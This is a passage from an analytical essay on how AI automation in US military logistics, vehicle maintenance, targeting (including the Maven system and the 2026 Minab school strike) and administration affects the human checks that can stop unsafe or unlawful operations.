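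The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool is a bigger project at an earlier stage. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, launched it with two commands and DLA in August 2025. Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs have contracts to build prototypes, according to Jamison's *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts* (2026). Military logisticians will keep testing the prototypes until at least March 2027. Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey, a logistics planner at US Northern Command, said in Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026) that AI can recommend solutions in seconds, while a group with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks.

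Toomey also makes a less familiar argument about candour. He said that people who have worked hard on a plan want it to win, and that AI can set out its strengths and weaknesses more objectively. He is probably right about people's attachment to their plans. If the program shows the commander that the shells will run out on day four, no junior officer has to find the courage to say so, and commanders may reject more bad plans at this step than before.

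But Toomey also wants the tool to be simple enough for senior leaders and operators who know little about logistics. A commander could then get a supply plan without asking a logistician, and would see only the objections the program's designers had thought of. The program could show that the shells will run out, but it would probably not prompt anyone to ask why a unit on a policing mission wanted so many.

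Other tools are still only planned or proposed. DEFCON AI announced a Marine Corps agreement worth $20 million in its first year and up to $115 million over five years, but the first year's work is mainly on the technical foundation for later tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, argue that decision-support systems could plan the resupply of artillery ammunition faster and with fewer people. They want this because faster targeting will use up ammunition sooner. Success would also loosen a supply limit that can restrain war. The tools they propose do not exist yet, and they see data as the main obstacle because much of it is in the slides and spreadsheets of individual units.

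### Ordering the movement

In February 2025 the Pentagon still planned and scheduled the movement of people and cargo around the world by hand, according to the Defense Innovation Unit (2025). Schedulers weigh cargo priority, vehicle capacity, maintenance, weather and crew limits. The unit had been working with the Air Force, the Navy and Transportation Command on a prototype tool for air schedules since late 2022, though it conceded that the existing methods worked "relatively well".

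Unlike the clerk or the forecaster, a scheduler knows what is moving, where and when. In 1917 such knowledge helped railwaymen scatter Kornilov's corps over eight lines on its way to Petrograd. A scheduling program would have searched for the clearest route, whether the trains carried troops or grain.

Coups are rare, and on most days a human scheduler's useful objections concern safety. Designers decide how software handles these concerns. If they make crew rest a fixed rule, the program will never assign a pilot who has flown too many hours, whereas a human scheduler under pressure sometimes will. If they instead let the program weigh crew rest against late cargo, it will sometimes assign that pilot without anyone having to agree.

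### Delivery and the deaths of convoy crews

Drivers run the greatest risk of anyone in the supply chain. Attacks on fuel and water convoys killed or wounded more than 3,000 American soldiers and contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2003 and 2007, according to the Army Environmental Policy Institute's *Sustain the Mission Project* (2009). In 2007 the Army suffered about one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan. At that rate, a unit running one convoy a day would have had about 15 people killed or wounded in a year.

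These casualties are the strongest argument for automating any support job. *Automating Army Convoys* traces the idea of robot convoys to the roadside bombs of those two wars, and adds that strategists expect future enemies to attack supply lines too. C4ISRNET (2018) calculated that removing the driver and escorts from each truck in a seven-truck convoy would free 14 to 21 soldiers.

*Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020), from the research organisation RAND, estimates how many fewer soldiers would be at risk in three kinds of convoy. In the most cautious, software drives the following trucks, but a soldier stays in each driver's seat to take over if necessary. This would put 28% fewer soldiers at risk. A crewed truck leading driverless ones would put 37% fewer at risk, and a fully driverless convoy 78% fewer. RAND also expected the cautious version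 to make soldiers 38% more productive, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Metal (Boots) On The Ground*. This is probably the same 28% saving expressed differently, since 72 soldiers doing the work of 100 would each do about 39% more.

In the unit with 15 casualties a year, the cautious convoy would prevent about four of them and the fully driverless convoy about twelve. These estimates assume that the remaining soldiers face the same danger as before and that the enemy attacks as often, and both could change. The cautious convoy keeps a driver in every truck, so it would save some lives without removing the people who might refuse to go.

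These were projections, and the technology has arrived slowly. In 2018 the Army gave the manufacturer Oshkosh $49 million to fit its trucks with autonomous equipment, amid hopes of robot trucks by 2020. In September 2020 it fielded 60 sets for testing, designed to let one crewed truck lead four driverless ones. For the 2022 budget year, Congress authorised $7.6 million to test the system, compared with $75 million for a robotic combat vehicle. The Army later started another prototype programme, the Ground Expeditionary Autonomy Retrofit System, to fit commercial self-driving kits to the same type of truck. RAND had warned that poor roads, open country and herds of animals would make combat zones much harder for driverless trucks than American highways, and that one halted truck could leave the whole convoy exposed.

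Ukrainian brigades have gone much further in using robots for supply, though over much shorter distances. They routinely send small tracked or wheeled robots, such as the Termit, to carry ammunition, food and water over the last few kilometres to the front, where Russian drones attack anything that moves. The robots also bring back wounded soldiers. Most are not autonomous, and an operator in a shelter steers them by camera. The operator can still refuse a mission and can still see a family on the road, although less clearly than a driver could. But the operator is fairly safe, and so no longer has the 343rd Quartermaster Company's reason for refusing, which was the danger to its own soldiers.

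The US Army's supply command in the Pacific already uses some autonomous boats, Major General Gavin Gardner said in Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026). Vessels over 100 feet long, which could carry four to eight shipping containers, are still experimental. Gardner would eventually like 30 to 100 medium-sized autonomous vessels, based from South Korea to Australia. American law sets a minimum crew for vessels, which makes the crew a human check that no commander can waive. Gardner wants the rules changed so that uncrewed vessels can enter port.

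An autonomous vessel still needs people to load and unload it. A photograph in Defense Daily's *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools* shows Marines at Okinawa preparing to load containers onto one during training in December 2025. The people who have refused arms shipments in recent years are dockworkers, and in a civilian port they could still refuse to load a vessel that has no crew.

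A driver can turn back at a weak bridge, stop for refugees or report that the cargo doesn't match the papers. But very few drivers seem to have used their position to stop an unlawful operation, while thousands of convoy crew members and passengers were killed or wounded. On present evidence, automating convoys to save those lives is worth losing the driver's check. The Army could also save lives by using less fuel and water, as the Army Environmental Policy Institute wanted. This would mean fewer convoys and would not remove any human check.

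### Which systems are in use

| System | Step | Stage of use | What its human counterpart could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA's supplier delivery model | Forecast | Routine since March 2025 | Almost nothing directly |
| DLA's automated orders and bots | Request | Routine | Typing errors, some fraud |
| Manifest | Allocation | A handful of units; theatre-wide use in testing | A plan that supplies can't support |
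| Joint Sustainment Decision Tool | Allocation | Prototype | The same |
| Air Logistics Optimization | Movement | Prototype in early 2025 | Unsafe or suspicious movements |
| US Army driverless trucks | Delivery | Tests and prototypes | One convoy, if nobody else will drive |
| US Army robot boats | Delivery | Some in use, larger ones experimental | One voyage |
| Ukrainian ground robots | Delivery | Routine, mostly under remote control | One trip |

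In the American systems, automation has gone furthest in jobs where staff had the least power to stop an operation. Most of the tools that would affect a logistics officer's power to declare a plan impossible are still being tested, so their buyers can still decide who will see a warning and who must respond to it.

### Repair and the power to ground a vehicle

Mechanics have a more formal power than anyone else in the chain. In the US Air Force, a mechanic who finds a dangerous fault marks a red X in the aircraft's records, and nobody may fly it until a qualified person clears the mark. The Army also uses an X for vehicles, which soldiers then call "deadlined". A commander can circle the X to allow limited use, but the record then shows that someone accepted the risk. Mechanics use this power to keep unsafe equipment out of service, not to resist wars they think are wrong. They could use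 it for either purpose, because a mechanic can always find something wrong with an old truck.

Predictive maintenance is meant to detect faults before a mechanic would find them. Sensors record temperature, vibration, oil pressure and other measurements, and a model compares these with readings from vehicles that later broke down and raises an alarm if a vehicle looks likely to fail soon. Armies want this because a breakdown that would mean a morning's delay in a depot can get people killed in a convoy.

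Suppose an army has 1,000 vehicles and 20 of them are about to fail. A model catches 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980:

| | About to fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |

Only 27% of the 67 vehicles the model flags have a fault, but the model is still useful for choosing which vehicles to inspect. If a proper inspection takes two hours, checking the flagged vehicles takes 134 hours, compared with 2,000 for the whole fleet, and can find 18 of the 20 faults. But an army that automatically grounded every flagged vehicle would lose the use of 49 sound ones.

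Somebody therefore has to be able to override an alarm, most obviously the mechanic who has inspected the vehicle. But mechanics who find nothing wrong after almost three in four alarms may stop inspecting. If they dismissed half the alarms without an inspection, about nine of the 18 failing vehicles would go back on the road. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the habit of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. This habit would be especially harmful in a long war. If hard use left 100 of the 1,000 vehicles about to fail, the same model would raise 90 true alarms and 45 false ones. Mechanics who had learned in peacetime to ignore the model would then be ignoring alarms that were right two times in three.

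The model also misses two of the 20 failing vehicles, and a mechanic who hears a knocking engine should be able to ground a vehicle even if the model has raised no alarm. Suppose a mechanic working alone would find 60% of failing vehicles, the mechanic's misses are independent of the model's, and either one can ground a vehicle. The mechanic alone would miss eight of the 20 and the model alone two, but together they would miss only 4%, or fewer than one vehicle on average. The army gets this benefit only if mechanics still inspect vehicles that have no alarm and commanders can't dismiss their concerns by saying "the system has cleared it".

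Whoever sets the model's sensitivity has more power than any mechanic over which vehicles go out. Before an offensive, a headquarters might adjust the model so that it caught 60% of failing vehicles and wrongly flagged only 1% of sound ones. Alarms would drop from 67 to about 22 and readiness would appear to jump, but eight failing vehicles would go out without an alarm instead of two. To get the same result from mechanics, a commander would have to circle the X on each vehicle and answer for it. An army that wants to keep that check should record who changes the sensitivity and why.

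American forces have not got this far with most equipment. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Marine Corps was still building algorithms for its aviation parts and maintenance tools. The Corps had started with the F-35 fighter, logged every consumable part and made two "notional" parts packages.

The Army's pilot programme, Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM), mainly helps soldiers find the right page of the manual. They describe a problem on a phone, tablet or laptop and get repair instructions. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* that it covers 200 to 250 of the Army's thousands of manuals and that about 4,000 users have given feedback. Early versions often made up answers, so the developers changed the system to draw directly on the digitised manuals. It does not yet forecast repairs,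 which a colonel on the programme called "the vision". Another official, Nicholaus Saacks, said in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (2026) that the Army wanted to take "cognitive and administrative burden" off soldiers.

Under AIAM, a supervisor still vets each fault a soldier logs and decides what level of repair it needs. This review is an independent check if the supervisor knows the equipment or inspects the vehicle, but it is much less useful if the supervisor reads the same AI answer as the soldier and agrees with it. Supervisors who learned their trade from paper manuals can probably tell when an answer is wrong, though their successors may find it harder.

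Digital maintenance records may strengthen another check, the investigation after a crash. Paper forms make it easy to sign off an inspection that nobody carried out, which soldiers call pencil-whipping. A system that recorded when each soldier logged a fault and when a supervisor downgraded it would give investigators much better evidence.

### China, jamming and corrupted data

China's armed forces are also putting AI into logistics, to supply units faster and over greater distances. They use cargo drones and uncrewed ground vehicles and rely heavily on commercial supply chains and civilian software. The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China’s new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026) argues that this makes their logistics vulnerable. An enemy could stop deliveries without destroying any drones, by jamming the radio links that guide the vehicles or feeding them false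 signals. It could also break into the software and corrupt the schedules, so that a delay in one place spread to others.

The models themselves have a weakness in wartime because they learn from stable peacetime data. War destroys roads, and units use up fuel and ammunition at rates that don't appear in that data. China has not fought a war since 1979, and most of its large exercises still assume reliable communications. Chinese military publications discuss these dangers openly, so its planners know about them. Nobody knows how well their precautions would work, which is true of any army that hasn't yet had to use them.

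Human checkpoints would make a failure of the automated supply system worse for China. Units would have to coordinate by hand, and the command structure requires many layers of approval before anyone can authorise another way of getting supplies. An army that automates its supply clerks' work can therefore be slow to respond when the system fails, because it still needs officials' permission but no longer has the people who knew how to do the work by hand.

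The United States has similar worries. Roberts has said that adversaries could disable AI-driven tools by attacking their connections, and protecting the data that feeds DLA's models has become a top priority, according to GovCIO's *DLA CIO*. DLA is also moving all its data into a single cloud environment. Until now, staff had to open several systems to see the agency's whole stock, which was inconvenient but made it less likely that one false entry would deceive everyone. If an intruder changes the shared record so that an empty depot appears full, the forecast, the allocation and the delivery schedule will all be wrong in the same way. A storekeeper who sees the bare shelves needs a way to correct the record or stop the plan that relies on it.

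## Intelligence processing and the Minab school strike

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that a building in Minab, a town in southern Iran, had become a primary school, though the US military's files still listed it as part of a naval base. The analyst noted the change in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the United States hit the school with at least one cruise missile, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

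American forces used the Maven Smart System throughout that campaign. Maven, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main AI-assisted platform for combining intelligence and managing targets. Many critics at first blamed AI for the deaths. Whether they were right depends on how raw intelligence becomes a target and which steps Maven performs.

### From raw intelligence to a target

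Satellites and drones take pictures, and other sensors pick up radio and telephone traffic. Nearly all of this material is useless. Detection means picking out the few things that deserve attention, such as a row of vehicles in an image or a meeting that two callers mention. Identification means deciding what they are. A long shape under a tarpaulin may be a missile or a stack of pipes. An intercept might settle the question, for example by showing that an artillery officer's phone is next to it every night.

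If the object is a building, analysts enter it in a database of potential targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the American database, where each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Planners can then work from the entry without looking at the images behind it. This saves a lot of work, but an entry can stay in use long after the enemy has moved out of the building.

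The official database, MIDB (Modernized Integrated Database), dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its content by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that American data on targets in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. An automated replacement, MARS (Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System), is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

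Target vetting is optional for commanders, but it is the step most likely to catch an outdated entry, provided analysts check the entry against newer information. Planners then choose a weapon, and the commander approves or rejects the strike.

### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to help analysts get through drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over, and the work continued. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes what the platform does today. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes what the platform cannot do and what changed after the Minab strike.

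| Step | What Maven does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Combines the data (179 sources at one command in 2024) | Decide where to point the sensors |
| Detection | Marks possible targets in images with a yellow box | Review the marks |
| Identification | Proposes a label | Accept or reject the label |
| Database entry | Cannot correct the official record | Enter and correct the record |
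| Vetting | Since the Minab strike, flags inconsistencies | Decide whether the intelligence is accurate |
| Weapon choice | Ranks the options by time, distance and fuel | Choose one |
| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse it |

People most need help with detection. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's satellites. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such software people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 72 minutes for analysis. If software did half of the gathering, the same analyst would have more than 20 hours. An armed force can use those hours to examine each target more closely or to get through more targets. Judging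 by the numbers from Iran, the US military seems to have mostly chosen more targets.

Maven also uses large language models to read and summarise documents. During the Iran campaign, these included Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. Defense One (2026) cautions against saying that Claude ran the targeting, because it was only one part of a larger platform. But an official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

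The public figures on accuracy are much less impressive, and they are old. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather. The software has improved a great deal since then. But these figures measure how well it recognises objects in images, and a program could recognise every building in Minab as a building without identifying one of them as a school.

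### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known measure of how many staff Maven saves comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of the 2,000-plus staff who handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. Many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American history.

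The web summary of CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes what the corps matched as "artillery firing efficiency". The exercises began with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. The comparison therefore covers how efficiently a team gets from finding a target to firing at it, but not how often the team would choose the wrong building in a real town. Probasco interviewed people who had built and used the system, but gives no output figures for either cell because Maven's details are too sensitive to publish.

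Most of the 2,000 people presumably never handled any given target, and if Cukor is right, they spent nearly all their time putting data together. So we can't conclude that Maven removed 1,980 people who might each have stopped a bad strike. The number of people who handle each order (k in the model of the chain) probably fell by far less than a factor of 100.

The change in p, each person's chance of stopping a bad order, may matter more. It depends on how much time the remaining people have. Army leaders hoped that firing units could make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. At that rate, if all 20 people in the cell did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

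### One platform with 100,000 users

Maven reportedly had just over 20,000 users in May 2025. In September 2026, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the number had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, and he linked the growth to the Iran war (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered officials to turn Maven into a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

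In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Staff used to move detections between those systems by hand. That was slow and surely caused mistakes, but whoever copied an entry also reread it. A shared platform can spread one false entry to every user, as DLA's single cloud environment could. But the Minab strike is a poor argument for keeping systems separate, because the correct information was in one system and the target was in another.

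### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International, in which a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Google Earth showed an outdoor play area by 2017. The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

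28 February was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the school was full of children and that only a few, who were in its prayer room, survived.

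Sources differ on how many people the strike killed. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded in an assessment last updated in October. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives the same minimum death toll, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. Iranian authorities put the total at 168, a figure Amnesty also uses, while Defense One gave 175.

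The highest count comes from Iranian state media, which reported 182 deaths, including 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Somebody may have mistaken the total of 168 deaths for the number of children. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records that Iran's judiciary announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120.

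President Trump suggested in March, without evidence, that Iran might have fired the missile. Eight munitions experts had identified an American-made Tomahawk in footage of a strike next to the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to Michigan Public (2026), a preliminary American assessment soon found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation. The commander responsible for the region later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

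### More than 1,000 targets on the first day

The school was one of thousands of places that American forces hit. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. By 9 April the total exceeded 13,000, according to figures from US Central Command (which runs American operations in the Middle East) cited in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

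These are counts of targets struck, so we cannot tell from them how many AI found. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. But a system can rank or summarise targets that people listed years earlier, and the compound in Minab was probably one of those.

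Maven's speed clearly loosened the limit that staff capacity puts on a campaign. If planners could have prepared only a tenth as many targets, they would have had to leave out about 900 on the first day. Nobody outside the military knows whether the compound in Minab would have been among the 100 that remained. If one target entry in 500 was badly wrong, a day with 100 targets would have an 18% chance of including at least one such error, and a day with 1,000 targets would have an 86% chance. (The error rate is an illustration.)

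### Old data, hurried commanders or AI

In March two sources told Reuters (2026) that the officials who prepared the target files appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the thousands of staff who gather intelligence and build target lists before a war.

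According to these sources, the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers had reviewed. The military's AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, so it would have had little to do with listing a fixed naval base. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new images, but the sources did not know whether anyone had done so.

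The Los Angeles Times then revealed the analyst's 2019 note and found that staff had reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it asked for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

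The New York Times reported that the military used images that were seven years old, according to The Decoder. That would date them to about 2019. But according to Erfan, a later Bloomberg investigation reported that a satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, even the old images showed a school. The reviewers may have trusted the database label more than the picture, or they may not have had time to examine it properly.

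CNN's sources put much of the blame on senior commanders, who they said had bypassed warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. The sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The warnings were part of the platform on which staff developed the targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), so in this account the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it.

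Bloomberg published the most detailed explanation of the strike in September 2026, based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan, who writes an openly partisan newsletter, summarises it at length. Investigators found that old intelligence, staff cuts (including deep cuts to civilian-protection staff) and overreliance on AI had all contributed to it. Staff using Maven built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

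Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike overstates the findings. In the text, AI is one of several contributing causes, and the complaint is that people relied on Maven for a check it did not perform. This is compatible with what Semafor's sources said in March, since they were mainly explaining how the school got on the list. Bloomberg's account also explains why nobody removed it in the last few days before the strike. The alerts that CNN describes are harder to reconcile with Maven's failure to flag the school. The platform may have warned that many entries were old without showing that this one was now a school.

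All of these accounts rely heavily on anonymous officials, many of whom have reason to favor a particular explanation. People who approved the strike would rather blame old data, while those who lost colleagues to the cuts have reason to blame the cuts. The evidence so far suggests that AI did not choose the school as a target. Maven probably made the mistake harder to catch by making a faster pace possible, although commanders decided to work at that pace.

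The review could settle some of this. The investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's reporting that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay secret until after 3 November at the earliest.

The military also passed up a standard way of learning from the strike. Analysts usually assess the damage from an attack in three stages. In the last, the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant intelligence. Analysts finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered the third. An American official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Other sources said the two could have run at the same time, and that Central Command let only a handful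 of officers see what the investigators' interviews had revealed. Other commanders were still launching strikes against Iran and could have used that information.

One source thought leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the president's claim to have "obliterated" them. The agency had begun that assessment without waiting for a request. After the press reported the results, the administration fired the agency's director. Analysts who saw this may be less willing to begin another assessment without being asked.

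### Would more analysts have caught the error?

Checking the list by hand would have taken few analysts compared with Maven's 100,000 users. Assuming an analyst needs half an hour to compare a recent image of a site with an old one and search for the address online, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, so 32 analysts could have done it in two eight-hour days. Keeping up with 13,000 targets over 38 days would have taken about 21 analysts working every day. Some sites would take much longer than half an hour.

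Finding those 32 people might have been difficult. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a "moribund" career field while the military spent two decades on counterterrorism. He said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. The shortage is therefore older than the Maven Smart System, and one could see the software as a response to it. Shanahan nevertheless said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

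More people would not have helped if they had only read the same false entry, as with the clinic in the model of the chain. Several reviews of the building in Minab did not correct the entry. The one analyst known to have noticed the change in 2019 needed a way to get the note into the target database, not more colleagues. Commanders who bypassed automatic warnings to save time might well have bypassed a team of analysts too, unless the analysts could keep a target off the list until they had checked it.

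American forces also made serious targeting errors before the Maven Smart System was in wide use. Lawfare reports that a US strike in October 2015 killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan. Another strike, in August 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after American forces misidentified them. Two cases are too few to establish an error rate, and nobody has published data showing whether strikes planned with Maven hit the wrong place more or less often.

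### Lavender and the 20-second review

Human review is also of little use if reviewers barely look. Six Israeli intelligence officers described such reviews in Gaza to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the names were wrong.

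The Israeli army disputed this, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. This requirement may have existed even if reviews took 20 seconds in practice, as the officers described. No public record establishes how long the reviews took.

If the officers are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. About 3,700 of those names would have been wrong, and checking that the target was a man would have caught only the women among them. In the model, a reviewer like this still counts towards k but adds almost nothing to the chance of stopping a bad strike.

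### AI cross-checks after Minab

Semafor's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake people made at Minab, because it can take in far more information. Software can compare images of every listed site and search the internet for every address without getting tired. Experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review.

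Central Command has since worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir on dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also draws on more public information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

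These checks could make a small team of analysts much more effective. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed sites have become schools, clinics or homes. If the software flags 9 of them, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, analysts have about 59 sites to examine. At half an hour each, that takes roughly 30 hours instead of 500, so two people could do it in two days. The tenth site would still get through, but the same two people working without software could check only 64 of the 1,000 and would probably find one bad entry or none. (The rates are illustrations, because Central Command has published no results.)

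A warning helps only if commanders act on it, and those who approved the Iranian targets had already bypassed one. That warning may have been easy to dismiss because it concerned the age of the intelligence, probably a problem with much of the target list. A message that a particular site now has a playground is harder to ignore. Central Command could also block approval of any strike flagged this way until a named analyst has checked a recent image and cleared the target. This would have delayed the Minab strike by perhaps half an hour.

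The new checks could also make people less careful. Some staff reportedly trusted Maven to catch old intelligence when it had no such function, and they have better reason to trust it now. Automation bias would then lead them to treat a missing flag as proof that a target is safe to strike. Public information can also be incomplete or false. Many village schools have no website, and an enemy who knows about the check could list a barracks as a school. In either case, an analyst has to be able to question the software's result.

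Maven still cannot correct MIDB, the official database, much of which staff maintain by hand. When Maven flags an old entry, somebody has to change the record. If nobody does, the corrected information stays in Maven, and a planner who opens the official entry will find the old description, as happened with the note from 2019.

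## Administration, contracts and legal review

Personnel offices create the posts of the analysts who maintain a target database, and finance offices approve their pay, but few administrators ever see a target. Some administrators have a protection that analysts and drivers lack, because American law specifies when they must refuse and can hold them personally liable if they don't.

### What administrators can hold up

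Suppose a general wants to send 500 reservists abroad and house them in rented barracks. A personnel office has to issue orders calling them up, because without orders they have no duty to report and no right to pay. A military lawyer advises on whether the mission is legal, and a contracting officer signs the lease. A certifying officer has to approve each bill before anyone pays it. Clerks file the records, and auditors may examine the whole operation a year or more later.

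| Step | What the official can do | Legal duty to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel orders | Question or delay them | Only if the order is plainly criminal |
| Legal advice | Warn the commander | No, because the commander decides |
| Contract award | Withhold a signature | Yes, if the contract breaks the rules |
| Payment | Withhold certification | Yes, and the officer may have to repay the money |
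| Records | Keep, correct or disclose them | Yes, if told to falsify them |
| Audit | Report what went wrong | No, because the money has already gone |

Any American service member must refuse a plainly criminal order. But military law presumes that orders are lawful, so a clerk who refuses one risks being wrong. A certifying officer, by contrast, takes a risk by approving a payment, because if it is illegal or incorrect, the officer personally owes the government the money unless the officer took reasonable care. If a $300,000 bill looks odd, the officer can ask for a legal ruling before signing, which delays the payment without anyone having to defy a superior.

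The Antideficiency Act applies more broadly. It forbids every federal employee, from clerk to general, to spend or commit money that Congress has not appropriated. Offenders can lose their jobs, and those who knowingly break the law can go to prison for up to two years, though no one is known to have been convicted.

These laws give administrators a second authority to obey, which the sailors at Port Chicago never had. An officer who refuses to certify a payment is following Congress, much as the bankers who refused to pay Kapp could say they were serving the lawful government.

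The duty is narrow, however, because a certifying officer can ask whether Congress provided money for a missile, but not whether the missile should have hit a particular building. A law from the Civil War also weakens Congress's control over the goods a campaign needs first, by letting the armed forces buy food, fuel, clothing, transport and medical supplies on credit when the money runs out.

Superiors can also take away an official's authority to sign. In the summer of 2019 the White House froze military aid to Ukraine, including $250 million in the Pentagon's budget. Mark Sandy, a career official in the White House budget office, normally signed the documents that controlled such money. He questioned whether the freeze was legal, and his superiors soon gave his signing authority to a political appointee. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later found that the freeze had broken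 the law, but by then the White House had released the aid.

In October 2025 a government shutdown threatened military pay. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to pay the troops anyway, and it used about $8 billion meant for research. Budget experts doubted that this was legal, but no official is publicly known to have refused to certify the payments. Refusing would have been unpopular with the troops, because it would have left about 1.3 million of them without pay.

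Personnel clerks have no comparable duty, so a government can automate their work without removing a legal check. Automation may still remove many practical obstacles. Russian officials used to have to hand a man his draft summons in person. Under a law of April 2023, a summons in an electronic register counts as delivered even if he never opens it, and he is then barred from leaving the country. This makes the draft much harder to avoid. The register might also prevent some of the mistakes of 2022, when officials summoned men who were too old, too ill or dead.

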